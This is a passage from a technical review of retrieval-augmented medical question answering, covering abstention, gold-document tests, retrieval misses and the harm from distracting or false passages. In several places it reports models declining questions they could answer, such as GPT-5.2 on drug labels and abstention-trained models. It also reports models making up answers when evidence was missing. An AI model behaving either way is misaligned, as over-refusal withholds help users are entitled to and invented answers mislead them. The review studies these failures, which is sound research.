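Since retrieval hurts mainly on questions the model already answers correctly, a system could search only when the model seems unsure. Chen, Qi and colleagues did this with general-knowledge questions. Their program measured uncertainty from the probability the model gave to its own closed-book answer, and searched only when uncertainty was above a threshold. Qwen2.5-72B scored 31.9% closed-book, 38.8% with a search on every question, and 40.5% with a search on three quarters of them.

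She and colleagues had less success with medical questions. They measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the probability that a random right answer got a higher confidence than a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.78 on MedQA and 0.89 on MMLU-Pro, where retrieval hardly mattered. On MedXpertQA, where retrieval mattered most, it scored 0.506, and the best threshold led to a search for every question.

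Part of the explanation may be that Qwen knew almost nothing on MedXpertQA. Its 14.8% falls to about 5% after correcting for guessing among ten options, so most of its right answers were lucky guesses, which no measure of confidence can pick out. But She and colleagues also tested five much larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on a sample of MedXpertQA. These models scored between 30.5% and 57.5%, and their AUROC was still only 0.41 to 0.61. She and colleagues recommend always searching when nobody has checked a model's confidence on the kind of question being asked.

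### "Sufficient Context" and the failure to decline

When a model's memory and the retrieved passages both fall short, the best response is to say so. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied how often models do this. They count the context as sufficient if the passages support some plausible answer to the question, even an incorrect one, so that a program can apply the definition without an answer key. An outdated guideline would therefore count as sufficient context even though the advice it supports is outdated.

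Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Simply checking whether the correct answer's words appear in the passages matched them on 81%. The table shows how four models of the time did on those 115 questions, 63 of which had sufficient context.

| Model | Right, sufficient context | Wrong, sufficient context | Right, insufficient context | Declined, insufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context |
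|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

With insufficient context, the models declined more often than they answered wrongly, but two of the three strongest still gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time. Joren and colleagues also used Gemini's labels to split three larger sets of general-knowledge questions, and the models often answered those wrongly too instead of declining. Retrieval made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions closed-book and 52% with passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%.

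On the larger sets, the strong models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Many of these answers came from memory, but some remained after Joren and colleagues removed every question the model could answer closed-book. An insufficient passage may still clarify an ambiguous question, or provide one fact the model needs when it already knows the others. Joren and colleagues don't report separate closed-book scores for questions with sufficient and insufficient context. Their tables therefore give *a*₁ and *a*₀ but not *m*₁ and *m*₀, so we cannot use the gain formula to calculate how much harm the insufficient passages did.

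### Deciding when to decline

The simplest policy is to decline whenever the context is insufficient. Out of every 100 questions, 30 have insufficient context, and the invented weak model gets 12 of those right and 18 wrong. Declining all 30 raises its accuracy on the questions it answers from 61% to 70%. The strong model gets 24 of the 30 right and 6 wrong, so the same policy loses four right answers for each wrong one it prevents.

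Whether declining is better than answering depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *c* points, then declining scores higher on average when *c* is greater than *a*₀ / (1 − *a*₀). This threshold is 0.67 for the weak model and 4 for the strong one. For a drug dose, *c* may well be far above 4.

In Joren and colleagues' guided abstention, one model labels the context as sufficient or not, and the answering model estimates the probability that its own answer is correct. A simple statistical model combines these to predict whether the answer is wrong, and the system declines to answer when the risk exceeds a threshold set by the operator. For the same share of questions answered, this raised accuracy on those questions by up to 2 to 10 points compared with using the self-estimate alone. The improvement was largest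 for Gemma on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often need two Wikipedia articles. On another set, where Gemma was right only 18% of the time overall, adding the sufficiency label did not improve accuracy.

They also tried to train Mistral 7B to decline questions by replacing a fifth of its training answers with "I don't know". On one question set, the trained versions declined about 2% of questions, compared with 12% for the untrained model, and gave more wrong answers.

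### Later tests of abstention

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, studied the same question with 27 newer models. Their questions concern the computer game Minecraft, and 300 of them ask about features added to the game's wiki after the searchable copy was made. The models acknowledged that they lacked the answer to 17.1% of these questions closed-book and 56.4% after one search. Retrieval therefore made models admit ignorance more often, the opposite of what Joren and colleagues found. But every question in the earlier study's main sets had an answer that a model might know, while these 300 were meant to be unanswerable from either memory or the searchable copy.

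Letting the models search up to two more times lowered the rate to 46.4% and barely changed accuracy on answerable questions. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither size nor release date had a detectable link with declining to answer. Models trained specifically to decline also declined questions they could have answered. One of them, with 3 billion parameters, rose from 35.7% to 89.3% on the unanswerable questions but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

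Models may detect more about the passages than their answers show. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models sets of five documents that were sufficient, insufficient or contradictory, with invented names so that the models could not rely on memory. Smaller models tended to answer regardless of instructions, and the larger ones that did decline also refused questions they could have answered. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads the prompt. The classifier identified the right category 69% to 91% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. For most of the models, prompts asking them to decide for themselves did little better than guessing.

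According to the survey of earlier work in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), explicitly telling small models to decline to answer works well when the evidence is missing but poorly when it is misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests the misleading case by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. Such a passage counts as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition, so a sufficiency check wouldn't catch the error either.

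There is little direct medical evidence. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators judged that a clinician would defer or ask for more information on 38 of 49 altered medical questions. The model declined to answer 5 of those 38 and 2 of the other 11.

### RAG-X and the "lucky guess"

Overall accuracy does not show whether a correct answer came from the retrieved passages. In *RAG-X* (March 2026), Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang tried to find out by checking, for each question, whether the search succeeded and whether the answer relied on the passages. Their main case has 59 questions on 11 guidelines from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises doctors on screening and prevention. The answering model, Llama-3.1-8B, received the top three passages for each question.

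The system answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 35% closed-book and 54% with the whole guideline in the prompt. Its search found the answer for 57.6% of the questions. Sivakumar and colleagues call the 14-point difference between accuracy and search success an "accuracy fallacy", since the system looks more accurate than it should, given the evidence it retrieved. They sort the questions as follows.

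| Label | Search found the answer | Answer adhered to the passages | Share | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective use | Yes | Yes | 49.2% | 29 |
| Lucky guess | No | Yes | 33.9% | 20 |
| Information blindness | Yes | No | 8.5% | 5 |
| Correct rejection | No | No | 8.5% | 5 |

An answer counts as adherent if another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave it a score of at least 0.7 out of 1 for being grounded in the retrieved passages. Sivakumar and colleagues describe a lucky guess as a correct answer without evidence, but they sort answers without checking whether they are correct. The first two rows contain 49 questions, and the system got only 42 right overall, so at least 7 of those 49 answers were wrong. At least 3 of the 20 lucky guesses must have been right, because the other rows contain only 39 questions, but all 20 could have been.

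The word "lucky" is also doubtful, because the test for a correct answer is looser than the test for a successful search. An answer counts as correct if its similarity in meaning to the reference answer is at least 0.70, or if it passes one of three other checks, including an approximate text match. A passage counts as containing the answer only if it includes the answer's exact text or at least 80% of its words, or has a sentence with a similarity of at least 0.75.

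Suppose a guideline sentence has a similarity of 0.72 to the reference answer and shares too few words with it to pass the other passage checks. If the model copies that sentence, its answer is correct and the judge finds it faithful to the passage, but the search counts as failed. RAG-X would label this a lucky guess, although the model used the passage correctly. An answer spread over several sentences could cause the same mistake, because the similarity check looks at one sentence at a time.

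A high adherence score is a reason to doubt the label, because the judge found support for the answer in passages that the matching rule had rejected. Either the judge or the matching rule is wrong, or the model faithfully repeated an irrelevant passage. In the last case, the answer was probably wrong, but it was not a guess.

At least 8 correct answers came without a detected passage, because there were 42 right answers and only 34 successful searches. But the published figures barely constrain the terms of the gain formula. If all 34 successful searches led to right answers, *a*₁ is 100% and *a*₀ is 32%. If all 25 failed searches led to right answers instead, *a*₁ is 50% and *a*₀ is 100%. The sample is also small, so the 14-point gap amounts to only 8 questions.

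Using the same matching rule for answers and passages, and having a person read the 20 disputed cases, would show how many searches actually failed. Sivakumar and colleagues also have the model's closed-book answers to the same questions. Checking those answers for the 20 cases would separate the questions the model could answer without passages from those it answered using a passage the matching rule missed.

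## Wrong answers when the right document is supplied

The gain formula shows how much a search adds, but not how many of the remaining errors a better search could fix. A gold-document test can estimate that. On the rare-case questions of Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 82.2% with the best search and 89.8% with the gold document, which here is the case report behind the question. Two subtractions divide up the errors that remained after the search:

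- 89.8 − 82.2 = 7.6 points is the estimated cost of retrieval, which a perfect search would recover.
- 100 − 89.8 = 10.2 points would remain even then. They come from the reader, from faulty questions or from the grader.

The cost of retrieval has two parts of its own. Let *s* be the share of questions for which the search returns the gold document, and let the shortfall be the gold-document score minus the retrieval score on a group of questions. Then:

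cost of retrieval = *s* × (shortfall when found) + (1 − *s*) × (shortfall when missed)

A loss of 7.6 points could come from a search that finds the document for 80% of questions, with a loss of 2 points on those and 30 points on the rest (1.6 + 6.0). It could also come from a search that always finds the document but returns so many other passages that the reader scores 7.6 points lower. A better retriever would help in the first case but might not in the second.

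The subtraction gives only an estimate, because another passage in the corpus may also answer the question. The model can then answer correctly even if the search misses the gold document.

### Rare cases with a known source report

To build the benchmark OGCareBench, Lee and colleagues collected 53,617 open-access case reports and sampled 1,500 of the recent, rarely cited ones. GPT-5.2 turned each suitable report into a question that describes the case up to the point where the doctors did something unusual, then asks for the next step. The correct answer is what the doctors did. In one case, a woman in her 70s is bleeding from swollen veins around the rectum, and fluid in the abdomen and a clotted vein rule out the standard procedures. The answer is to reach the swollen vein with a needle through an opening at the back of the pelvis.

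Claude 4 Opus then reworded the questions, changed details such as age, and added irrelevant conditions so that a search could not simply match the report's wording. Eight physicians rated the results from 1 to 5, and Lee and colleagues kept the 639 questions rated 4 or 5.

Of the 15 retrievers tested, nine ranked the source report first for fewer than half of the questions. The best was BGE-large, a general-purpose embedding model, which ranked it first for 64.3% and among the top five for 82.9%. BM25 ranked it first for 56.0%, ahead of 12 of the 14 embedding models, while MedCPT did so for only 20.8%. Retrieval was difficult partly because the texts were long, with reports averaging about 2,700 tokens and questions about 480. When Lee and colleagues cut every text off at 512 tokens instead of splitting it into chunks, BGE-large ranked the source report first for only 35.2% of questions.

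The design also favours retrieval because the corpus includes the source report for every question. In practice, there may be no published case that matches a doctor's unusual patient.

The table gives the scores of all nine models. "Best retrieval" is the highest score among the combinations of three retrievers and one, three or five reports.

| Model | Closed-book | Best retrieval | Gold report | Cost of retrieval (points) | Still wrong with the gold report |
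|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0% | 82.2% | 89.8% | 7.6 | 10.2% |
| GPT-o4-mini | 51.8% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 6.6 | 15.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 74.0% | 84.4% | 10.4 | 15.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 48.2% | 76.7% | 86.7% | 10.0 | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6% | 76.7% | 86.5% | 9.8 | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9% | 72.6% | 82.5% | 9.9 | 17.5% |
| Llama 3-Med42 70B | 42.1% | 63.4% | 78.1% | 14.7 | 21.9% |
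| OpenBioLLM 70B | 37.6% | 63.1% | 76.1% | 13.0 | 23.9% |
| MedGemma 27B | 37.1% | 64.0% | 78.7% | 14.7 | 21.3% |

The six general-purpose models made more errors with the gold report than retrieval added. The choice of model to read the reports mattered as much as the search. GPT-5.2 did better with retrieved reports than any of the three medical models did with the gold report. Because the table uses the best of several set-ups, it probably slightly understates the errors that retrieval adds.

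Limits on prompt length caused some of the drop in scores. OpenBioLLM scored 63.1% with one report and 47.6% with three. It accepts about 8,000 tokens, and three reports of average length exceed that even without the question.

The runs with a single retrieved report allow a rough estimate of accuracy when the right report is missing. Given only the report that BGE-large ranked first, GPT-5.2 scored 76.8%. That report was the right one for 64.3% of questions. If GPT-5.2 answered 89.8% of those correctly, as it did with the gold report, they contributed 57.7 points. The other 19.1 points would have come from the remaining 35.7% of questions, so its accuracy on those would be about 53%.

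This is 36 points below the gold score but close to the 56.0% that GPT-5.2 scored from memory. The same calculation for the other eight models gives figures within six points of their closed-book scores. On this test, retrieval misses seem to have lowered scores mainly because the model did not see the right report, and reading a wrong one seems to have done little damage. The estimate assumes that questions with easily found reports are no easier to answer than the others, which may not be true.

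OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, which planned its own searches and could use both the corpus and the web, scored 53.5%, while GPT-o4-mini scored 77.8% with three reports from an ordinary search.

### Errors with the source report in the prompt

Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to classify the errors that models made when given the gold report into five types, and checked some of the results by hand. The table gives their example of each type.

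| Failure type | Answer key | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective misalignment: does a different task from the one asked | Arrange emergency angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels | Angiography, plus embolization to block the bleeding vessel |
| Document grounding: doesn't use the answer in the report | A CT scan of the heart's arteries | An ultrasound inside the artery, which the doctors had already done |
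| Granularity mismatch: too general or too specific | Remove part of the small intestine | "Conversion surgery", the general category |
| Stage misbinding: picks a step from the wrong point in the treatment | Inflate a balloon to steady the catheter | Advance the guidewire, which is the step after that |
| Constraint erosion: leaves out a required part | Readmit the patient, start the drug pembrolizumab and repeat the brain scan | Start pembrolizumab |

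Objective misalignment was the main type of error for the strongest general-purpose models, accounting for more than 40% of the errors of GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both Claude models. These models typically understood the report but added later steps or combined several treatments when the question asked for one. The medical models more often failed to use the report. Poor document grounding was the main cause of 35.3% of MedGemma's errors and 28.6% of Llama 3-Med42's.

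Some of the answers marked wrong here may be medically acceptable. Embolization is a common treatment once angiography has located a bleeding vessel, and a doctor might well accept an answer that includes both. The answer key records what one team did, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have more than one appropriate next step. They also instructed the grader, GPT-5.2, to mark an answer wrong when unsure.

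Physicians disagreed with 7 of the 100 gradings they checked, which is a high rate compared with the 10.2% of questions (about 65) that GPT-5.2 was marked as getting wrong with the gold report. The 10.2% therefore probably overstates how often GPT-5.2 failed, although the grader may also have marked some wrong answers as correct. GPT-5.2 also drafted the questions, which may have given it an advantage over the other models.

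### Drug labels and a shared ceiling

Xiong and colleagues used a much larger set of 17,223 questions for their tests on US drug labels. Of these, 9,888 concern one section of a label, 3,400 combine two sections, and 3,935 have no answer in the label. One question is about the starting adult dose of the sleep-disorder drug Wakix (8.9 mg once a day). GPT-4o mini wrote the questions, and three FDA assessors rated a sample of 50 for relevance.

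The table gives results for five of the ten models and the average of all ten.

| Model | One section: closed-book | Whole label | Gold passages | Two sections: closed-book | Whole label | Gold passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 50.0% | 77.7% | 0.3% | 25.6% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.6% | 53.0% | 78.6% | 37.0% | 47.3% | 79.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.9% | 56.2% | 79.4% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 72.8% |
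| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 54.6% | 81.0% | 51.5% | 46.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2% | 54.1% | 81.7% | 45.2% | 41.7% | 80.6% |
| Average of ten | 22.1% | 52.6% | 79.4% | 33.8% | 40.4% | 74.2% |

On questions about one section, all ten models scored between 77.6% and 81.7% when given the gold passages. Llama 3.1 8B could answer almost none of the questions without the passages, but with them it scored within four points of GPT-5.2. If the remaining errors were mostly reading mistakes, stronger models should have made far fewer of them. The narrow range suggests that many of the errors come from the questions and the grading, which are the same for every model.

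A small check of the grader, GPT-5.1, supports this. Human annotators judged 19 answers to one-section questions, and their results imply that they accepted 12. The grader accepted eight of those 12 and none of the other seven. It can't have been this strict throughout, because rejecting a third of all correct answers would have capped every score at about 67%. But it seems to have erred towards rejecting correct answers. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the grader may fail a fuller correct answer because each reference answer comes from a narrow passage.

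The choice of reader mattered more on questions about two sections, where gold-passage scores ranged from 65.3% to 82.2%. GPT-4o mini scored highest, ahead of the much newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Since GPT-4o mini also wrote the questions and reference answers, they may suit its way of answering. Some of the questions are also strange, such as one about how the peak blood level of a stimulant compares with the strength of the bottled solution.

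No model in this study answered from retrieved passages, so we don't know how much accuracy retrieval would lose, but we can estimate it roughly for GPT-5.2 on one-section questions. The best retriever, which gave BM25 and embeddings equal weight, returned 76.0% of the gold passages in its top five. GPT-5.2 scored 81.7% when given only the gold passages. If it did as well whenever the retriever found the gold passage, it would score about 62% (0.76 × 81.7) even if it got every other question wrong, and about 69% if it kept its closed-book accuracy on those questions. Both estimates are above the 54.1% it scored with the whole label, which suggests that it would do better with the retriever's top five passages than with the full text.

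Two further results help explain why models did so badly when given the whole label. Accuracy fell as labels grew longer, with a correlation of −0.57 between length and average accuracy on one-section questions. Models also declined many questions that the label did answer. GPT-5.2 failed to answer 45.9% of the one-section questions correctly, and nearly half of those failures were questions it declined (20.7% of all one-section questions). It declined 36.6% of the two-section questions. Claude Opus 4.6 declined far fewer (11.1% and 17.4%), but it made up answers to 22.6% of the questions that had no answer, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.2.

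### A better search with no better answers

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) tested whether a better retriever improves the answers, as it should if failed searches were the main problem. The test used an Android app for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, where internet access is unreliable. The app searches 63,650 passages from 87 guidelines and passes the top three to Gemma 4 E4B, a 4-billion-parameter Google model that runs on the device.

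The test used 312 patient cases written by nurses in Kenya. For each case, a language model graded how many key facts from an expert's reference answer appeared in the app's answer, with half credit for partial mentions. Ren replaced Gecko, the app's first retriever, with EmbeddingGemma, and also ran the model with no retrieval. The table includes a second round that used a revised prompt, with instructions to give concrete first steps before advising referral.

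| Retriever | Relevant passages in the top three | Key facts in the answer, original prompt | Key facts in the answer, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.8% | 32.8% |
| Gecko | 27.0% | 12.5% | 26.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 39.6% | 12.6% | 27.9% |

The better retriever raised the average number of relevant passages from about 0.8 to 1.2 out of three, but the answers barely changed. The model's answers contained more key facts when it had no passages. Another run of the EmbeddingGemma set-up with the original prompt scored 13.9% instead of 12.6%. Differences of about a point therefore mean little, but scores were roughly five points lower with retrieval than without it.

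Better passages may not improve a small reader model's answers, partly because the model sometimes doesn't commit to an answer. With the original prompt, the model told the user to see a doctor in about a third of cases, and a better passage cannot add key facts to such a reply. This is only part of the explanation, because the revised prompt cut these replies to about 3% and the model still did best without passages.

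A second possibility is that the passages were on the right topic but lacked the facts needed to answer the question, in which case a small model that stays close to its passages will give a vague answer. On a relevance scale from 0 to 6, EmbeddingGemma's top three passages averaged 2.13. Ren describes two versions of a question about the same pregnant patient. When the question mentioned "severe nausea", the search returned a management section that named specific drugs, and the answer recommended three anti-sickness drugs by name. When it used the medical term, hyperemesis gravidarum, the search returned a definition and a student exercise, and the answer said only that "an antiemetic" would be given.

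Three short passages may also contain only part of a treatment protocol, and a small model has less knowledge for filling in the rest.

Most of the passages that reached the reader on the Kenyan cases were still irrelevant, which gives reason to doubt Ren's conclusion that on-device retrieval is essentially solved and that the remaining problem is the reader. The guidelines themselves were less of a limitation, because they usually contained the right text, though it often did not rank in the top three. When Ren pooled the top 20 passages from seven retrievers, 89.4% of the cases had at least one passage with complete, specific information.

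Ren tested whether answers based on gold passages contradicted those passages or added claims the passages did not support. This happened in 2.6% to 3.6% of 2,989 answers, depending on the prompt. An answer can pass this check and still leave out most of the key facts, so the result can't replace a gold-document score, which would help settle the matter.

Small model size isn't the whole explanation either. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against physicians' criteria, retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 for a 33-billion-parameter model. Ren suggests that larger models have already learned what the guidelines recommend, so the passages mostly distract them. No clinician checked the app's answers, and all the results depend on automatic grading.

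### Newer models on long documents

The most recent evidence on how newer models handle a missed document comes from outside medicine. In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,452 questions about documents such as financial reports, research papers and manuals. People wrote the questions and marked the pages needed to answer them. The models received images of the marked pages, the top three pages from a search, or the whole document, which they read in batches if it was long. Partly correct answers earned half a point.

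| Model | Question only | Gold pages | Top three pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1% | 81.2% | 74.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0% | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 70.5% | 51.7% | 46.1% |

When given all pages, the two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra came within 2.3 to 4.8 points of their gold-page scores. In a different test, GPT-5.2 lost 27.6 points on one-section questions when it read a whole drug label instead of the gold passages. Newer models probably handle long documents better, although the two tests are not directly comparable.

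Even with the gold pages, the best model lost nearly a fifth of the marks, and much of this loss came from misread tables. On tables in financial reports, the nine models averaged only 28.9% with the gold pages. When Sourati and colleagues added human transcriptions of the tables, GPT-5.4's accuracy on these questions rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. Dosing tables in scanned guidelines might cause similar errors, which tests that use only plain text would not detect.

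Sourati and colleagues also measured the two parts of the loss from retrieval separately. They excluded questions about single-page charts, which require no search. The top three retrieved pages included every gold page for 886 of the remaining 1,039 questions and missed at least one for the other 153.

The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points below their gold-page scores when the search found every gold page, and 35 to 39 points below when it missed one. At the midpoints of these ranges, retrieval lowers the overall score by 0.853 × 3 + 0.147 × 37, or about 8 points. Misses affected about one question in seven but caused roughly two thirds of this loss. GPT-5.4, tested separately with matching prompts, similarly lost 8.0 points, 5.1 of them from misses.

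One or two extra pages therefore did little to mislead the strongest models, and better search would help them more than better reading of the results. Failing to retrieve the right document may matter less for medical questions that a model can often answer from memory, but in this test no model scored above 21.4% without the document.

By contrast, even when the search had found every gold page, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points below its gold-page score and Gemini 2.5 Flash 25.9 points below. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. The most likely cause is the extra pages the search returned, because the prompt and image quality were the same in both conditions and the shortfall disappeared on single-page charts, where the search could not add other pages.

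## How irrelevant and false passages overturn correct answers

A retrieved passage can turn a correct answer into a wrong one in three ways. Suppose the man back from Cancun asks how to treat his chlamydia and, without retrieval, the model correctly answers a week of doxycycline.

- A distractor, such as a passage on insulin pumps, takes up space in the prompt and makes the useful passages harder to pick out.
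- A misapplied passage is true and on topic but concerns a different case. Newborns with chlamydia receive erythromycin, so a passage on their treatment could lead the model to recommend erythromycin to him.
- A false passage makes a wrong claim about the question itself. An example is a web page claiming that one dose of penicillin cures chlamydia.

The false passage creates a knowledge conflict, which is a contradiction between a passage and the model's parametric knowledge or between two passages. The misapplied passage only seems to contradict the remembered answer, because both are true.

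### How a passage shifts the odds

A reader model computes the probability of each possible answer from the whole prompt. A passage that supports an answer usually makes that answer more probable. Whether the final answer changes depends on how probable each option was without the passage and how much the passage shifts those probabilities.

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) reports these probabilities for two models on the question "Can cell phones cause cancer?", to which the correct answer is no. Meditron3-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra medical training.

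| Probability of "no" | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron3-8B | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The odds of "no" are its probability divided by the probability of "yes". For Llama, the incorrect document cut the odds from 2.6 to 0.15, a factor of about 17, and the answer flipped. For Meditron, it only halved the odds, from 2.8 to 1.4, and the answer stayed the same. An answer flips when the factor is larger than the starting odds. If Llama had started out 99% sure of "no", the same factor would have left odds of nearly 6 to 1 in favour of "no". This simplifies by assuming that a document changes the odds by the same factor whatever the starting odds, but it explains why less confident answers flip more easily.

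Making a model more resistant to retrieved passages can lower its accuracy. Suppose a model is right from memory on 80% of questions, the passages are right on 90%, and the errors are independent. The passage is right and memory wrong on 18% of questions, and memory is right and the passage wrong on 8%. A model that always follows the passage scores 90%, one that always ignores it scores 80%, and one that always picks the right source scores 98%. If the model that always follows the passage instead ignores a random half of the passages that contradict its memory, it gains 4 points and loses 9, so its score falls to 85%. Resisting passages helps only if the model can tell bad passages from good ones, or if bad passages are common.

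### Twenty unrelated documents

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) includes a small controlled test of distractors alongside a much larger benchmark. The test used 100 PubMedQA questions for which a language model judged that all four of the paper's search methods had returned enough information to answer. Five open models answered these questions without retrieval, with the retrieved PubMed abstracts (normally five per question), and with those abstracts plus 20 unrelated documents. The table gives the results for BM25 search.

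| Model | No retrieval | Relevant passages | With 20 unrelated documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The relevant passages raised Llama 3.1 70B's score by 25 points, and adding the unrelated documents lowered it by 40. With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly ten points. The 40-point loss is therefore far too large to be chance, but the small differences in the table mean little.

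The gain did not appear in every model. Neither Qwen model beat its closed-book score with any of the four search methods, and Mistral gained five points with BM25 but lost seven with MedCPT. The harm from unrelated documents was more consistent, with accuracy below the closed-book score in all 20 combinations of model and search method. These results are not independent, because every combination used the same 100 questions.

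Some of the scores are suspiciously low, falling below the 0.33 or so expected from random guessing among "yes", "no" and "maybe". Documents that just hid the evidence should have brought scores only back towards closed-book levels. One possible reason for the lower scores is that the models chose "maybe" more often when most of the prompt was off topic. That is a reasonable response, but "maybe" is rarely the correct answer in PubMedQA.

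Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe the added text as a small amount of distracting context, but it made up about four fifths of the documents. A system that gives the model six well-ranked passages would rarely include such a large share of distracting text, though one that supplies 32 easily could. The age of the models probably matters too. In the tests on long documents, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only two to four points when a search returned one or two unneeded pages along with the right ones.

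### True passages about the wrong case

Misapplied passages are harder to remove than distractors because they closely match the question. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares them with false passages that support the same wrong answer. Its 959 multiple-choice questions are not medical. One question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The misapplied passage gives the true figure for 2016, the false passage presents that figure as the one for 2015, and the gold passage gives the correct figure for 2015. An outdated guideline is like the misapplied passage because it accurately records earlier advice.

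Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered each question closed-book, and the researchers kept the questions each model got right. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer when given a passage that supported it.

| Passage | Alone | After the gold passage | Before the gold passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misapplied | 29.3% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| False | 75.4% | 3.9% | 38.1% |

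The gold passage almost entirely undid the harm from misapplied passages, probably because the two do not contradict each other and the model can identify which one fits the question. Misapplied passages are therefore mainly a danger when the search misses the right one. False passages still did a lot of damage when they came before the gold passage. Retrieval systems usually list passages by rank, so a false passage ranked above a correct one could do this kind of damage.

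The switching rate for misapplied passages varied widely by model and question set. OLMo 2 13B switched 72.8% of the time, and the other five models between 16.4% and 26.1%. Across question sets, the rate ranged from 7.6% in one of the two sets where the passage concerned a different place to 73.6% in the set where it concerned a different person or thing with the same name. Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses. On a subset of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues kept only those a model got right with the options in three different orders, and the switching rate fell from 27.7% to 18.4% for misapplied passages and from 71.1% to 55.3% for false ones.

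In separate prompts, the models correctly classified 62.4% of the misapplied passages as not applicable to the question. They still chose the wrong answer on 20.3% of the questions with those passages, compared with 66.1% of the questions where they had classified the passage as applicable.

In medicine, the mismatch may concern the patient's age, the stage of pregnancy or the action the user is asking about. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, John and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline maternal-health assistant for Android phones. Clinicians had validated its corpus, and the software checked each passage for topic, life stage, timing and country before passing it on. The researchers used language models to score answers to 74 questions with and without the passages that passed these checks. The passages improved 11 answers and left 52 about the same, but made four worse, about one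 in twenty, even though every passage was true and on topic. Another seven answers scored lower with retrieval, but without clear evidence that the passages were to blame.

### Web pages that contradict each other

*HealthContradict* uses real web pages, which average about 2,300 words. Its 81 questions ask whether a treatment helps with a health problem, and they come from a search competition whose assessors had judged which answer each page supported. Zhang and colleagues made 920 pairs of pages, each with one page that supports the right answer and one that supports the wrong answer.

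Each model answered yes or no under five prompts: no document, the correct document, the incorrect document, and both documents in each order.

| Model | No document | Correct | Incorrect | Correct, then incorrect | Incorrect, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
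| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 87.6% | 41.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% |

GPT-4o gained 20 points from a correct document and lost 13 from an incorrect one. If each question came with one document, documents would help GPT-4o on balance as long as fewer than 61% of them were incorrect (20 / (97.5 − 64.5)). The same calculation gives a threshold of about 29% for both GPT-4.1 mini and Meditron3-8B.

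The wording of the prompts affects how to interpret the losses. The prompt without a document instructed the model to use its own knowledge, and the other four instructed it to answer from the documents. A model that repeated an incorrect document was following instructions, so GPT-4o's 64.5% partly measures how often it did not follow them.

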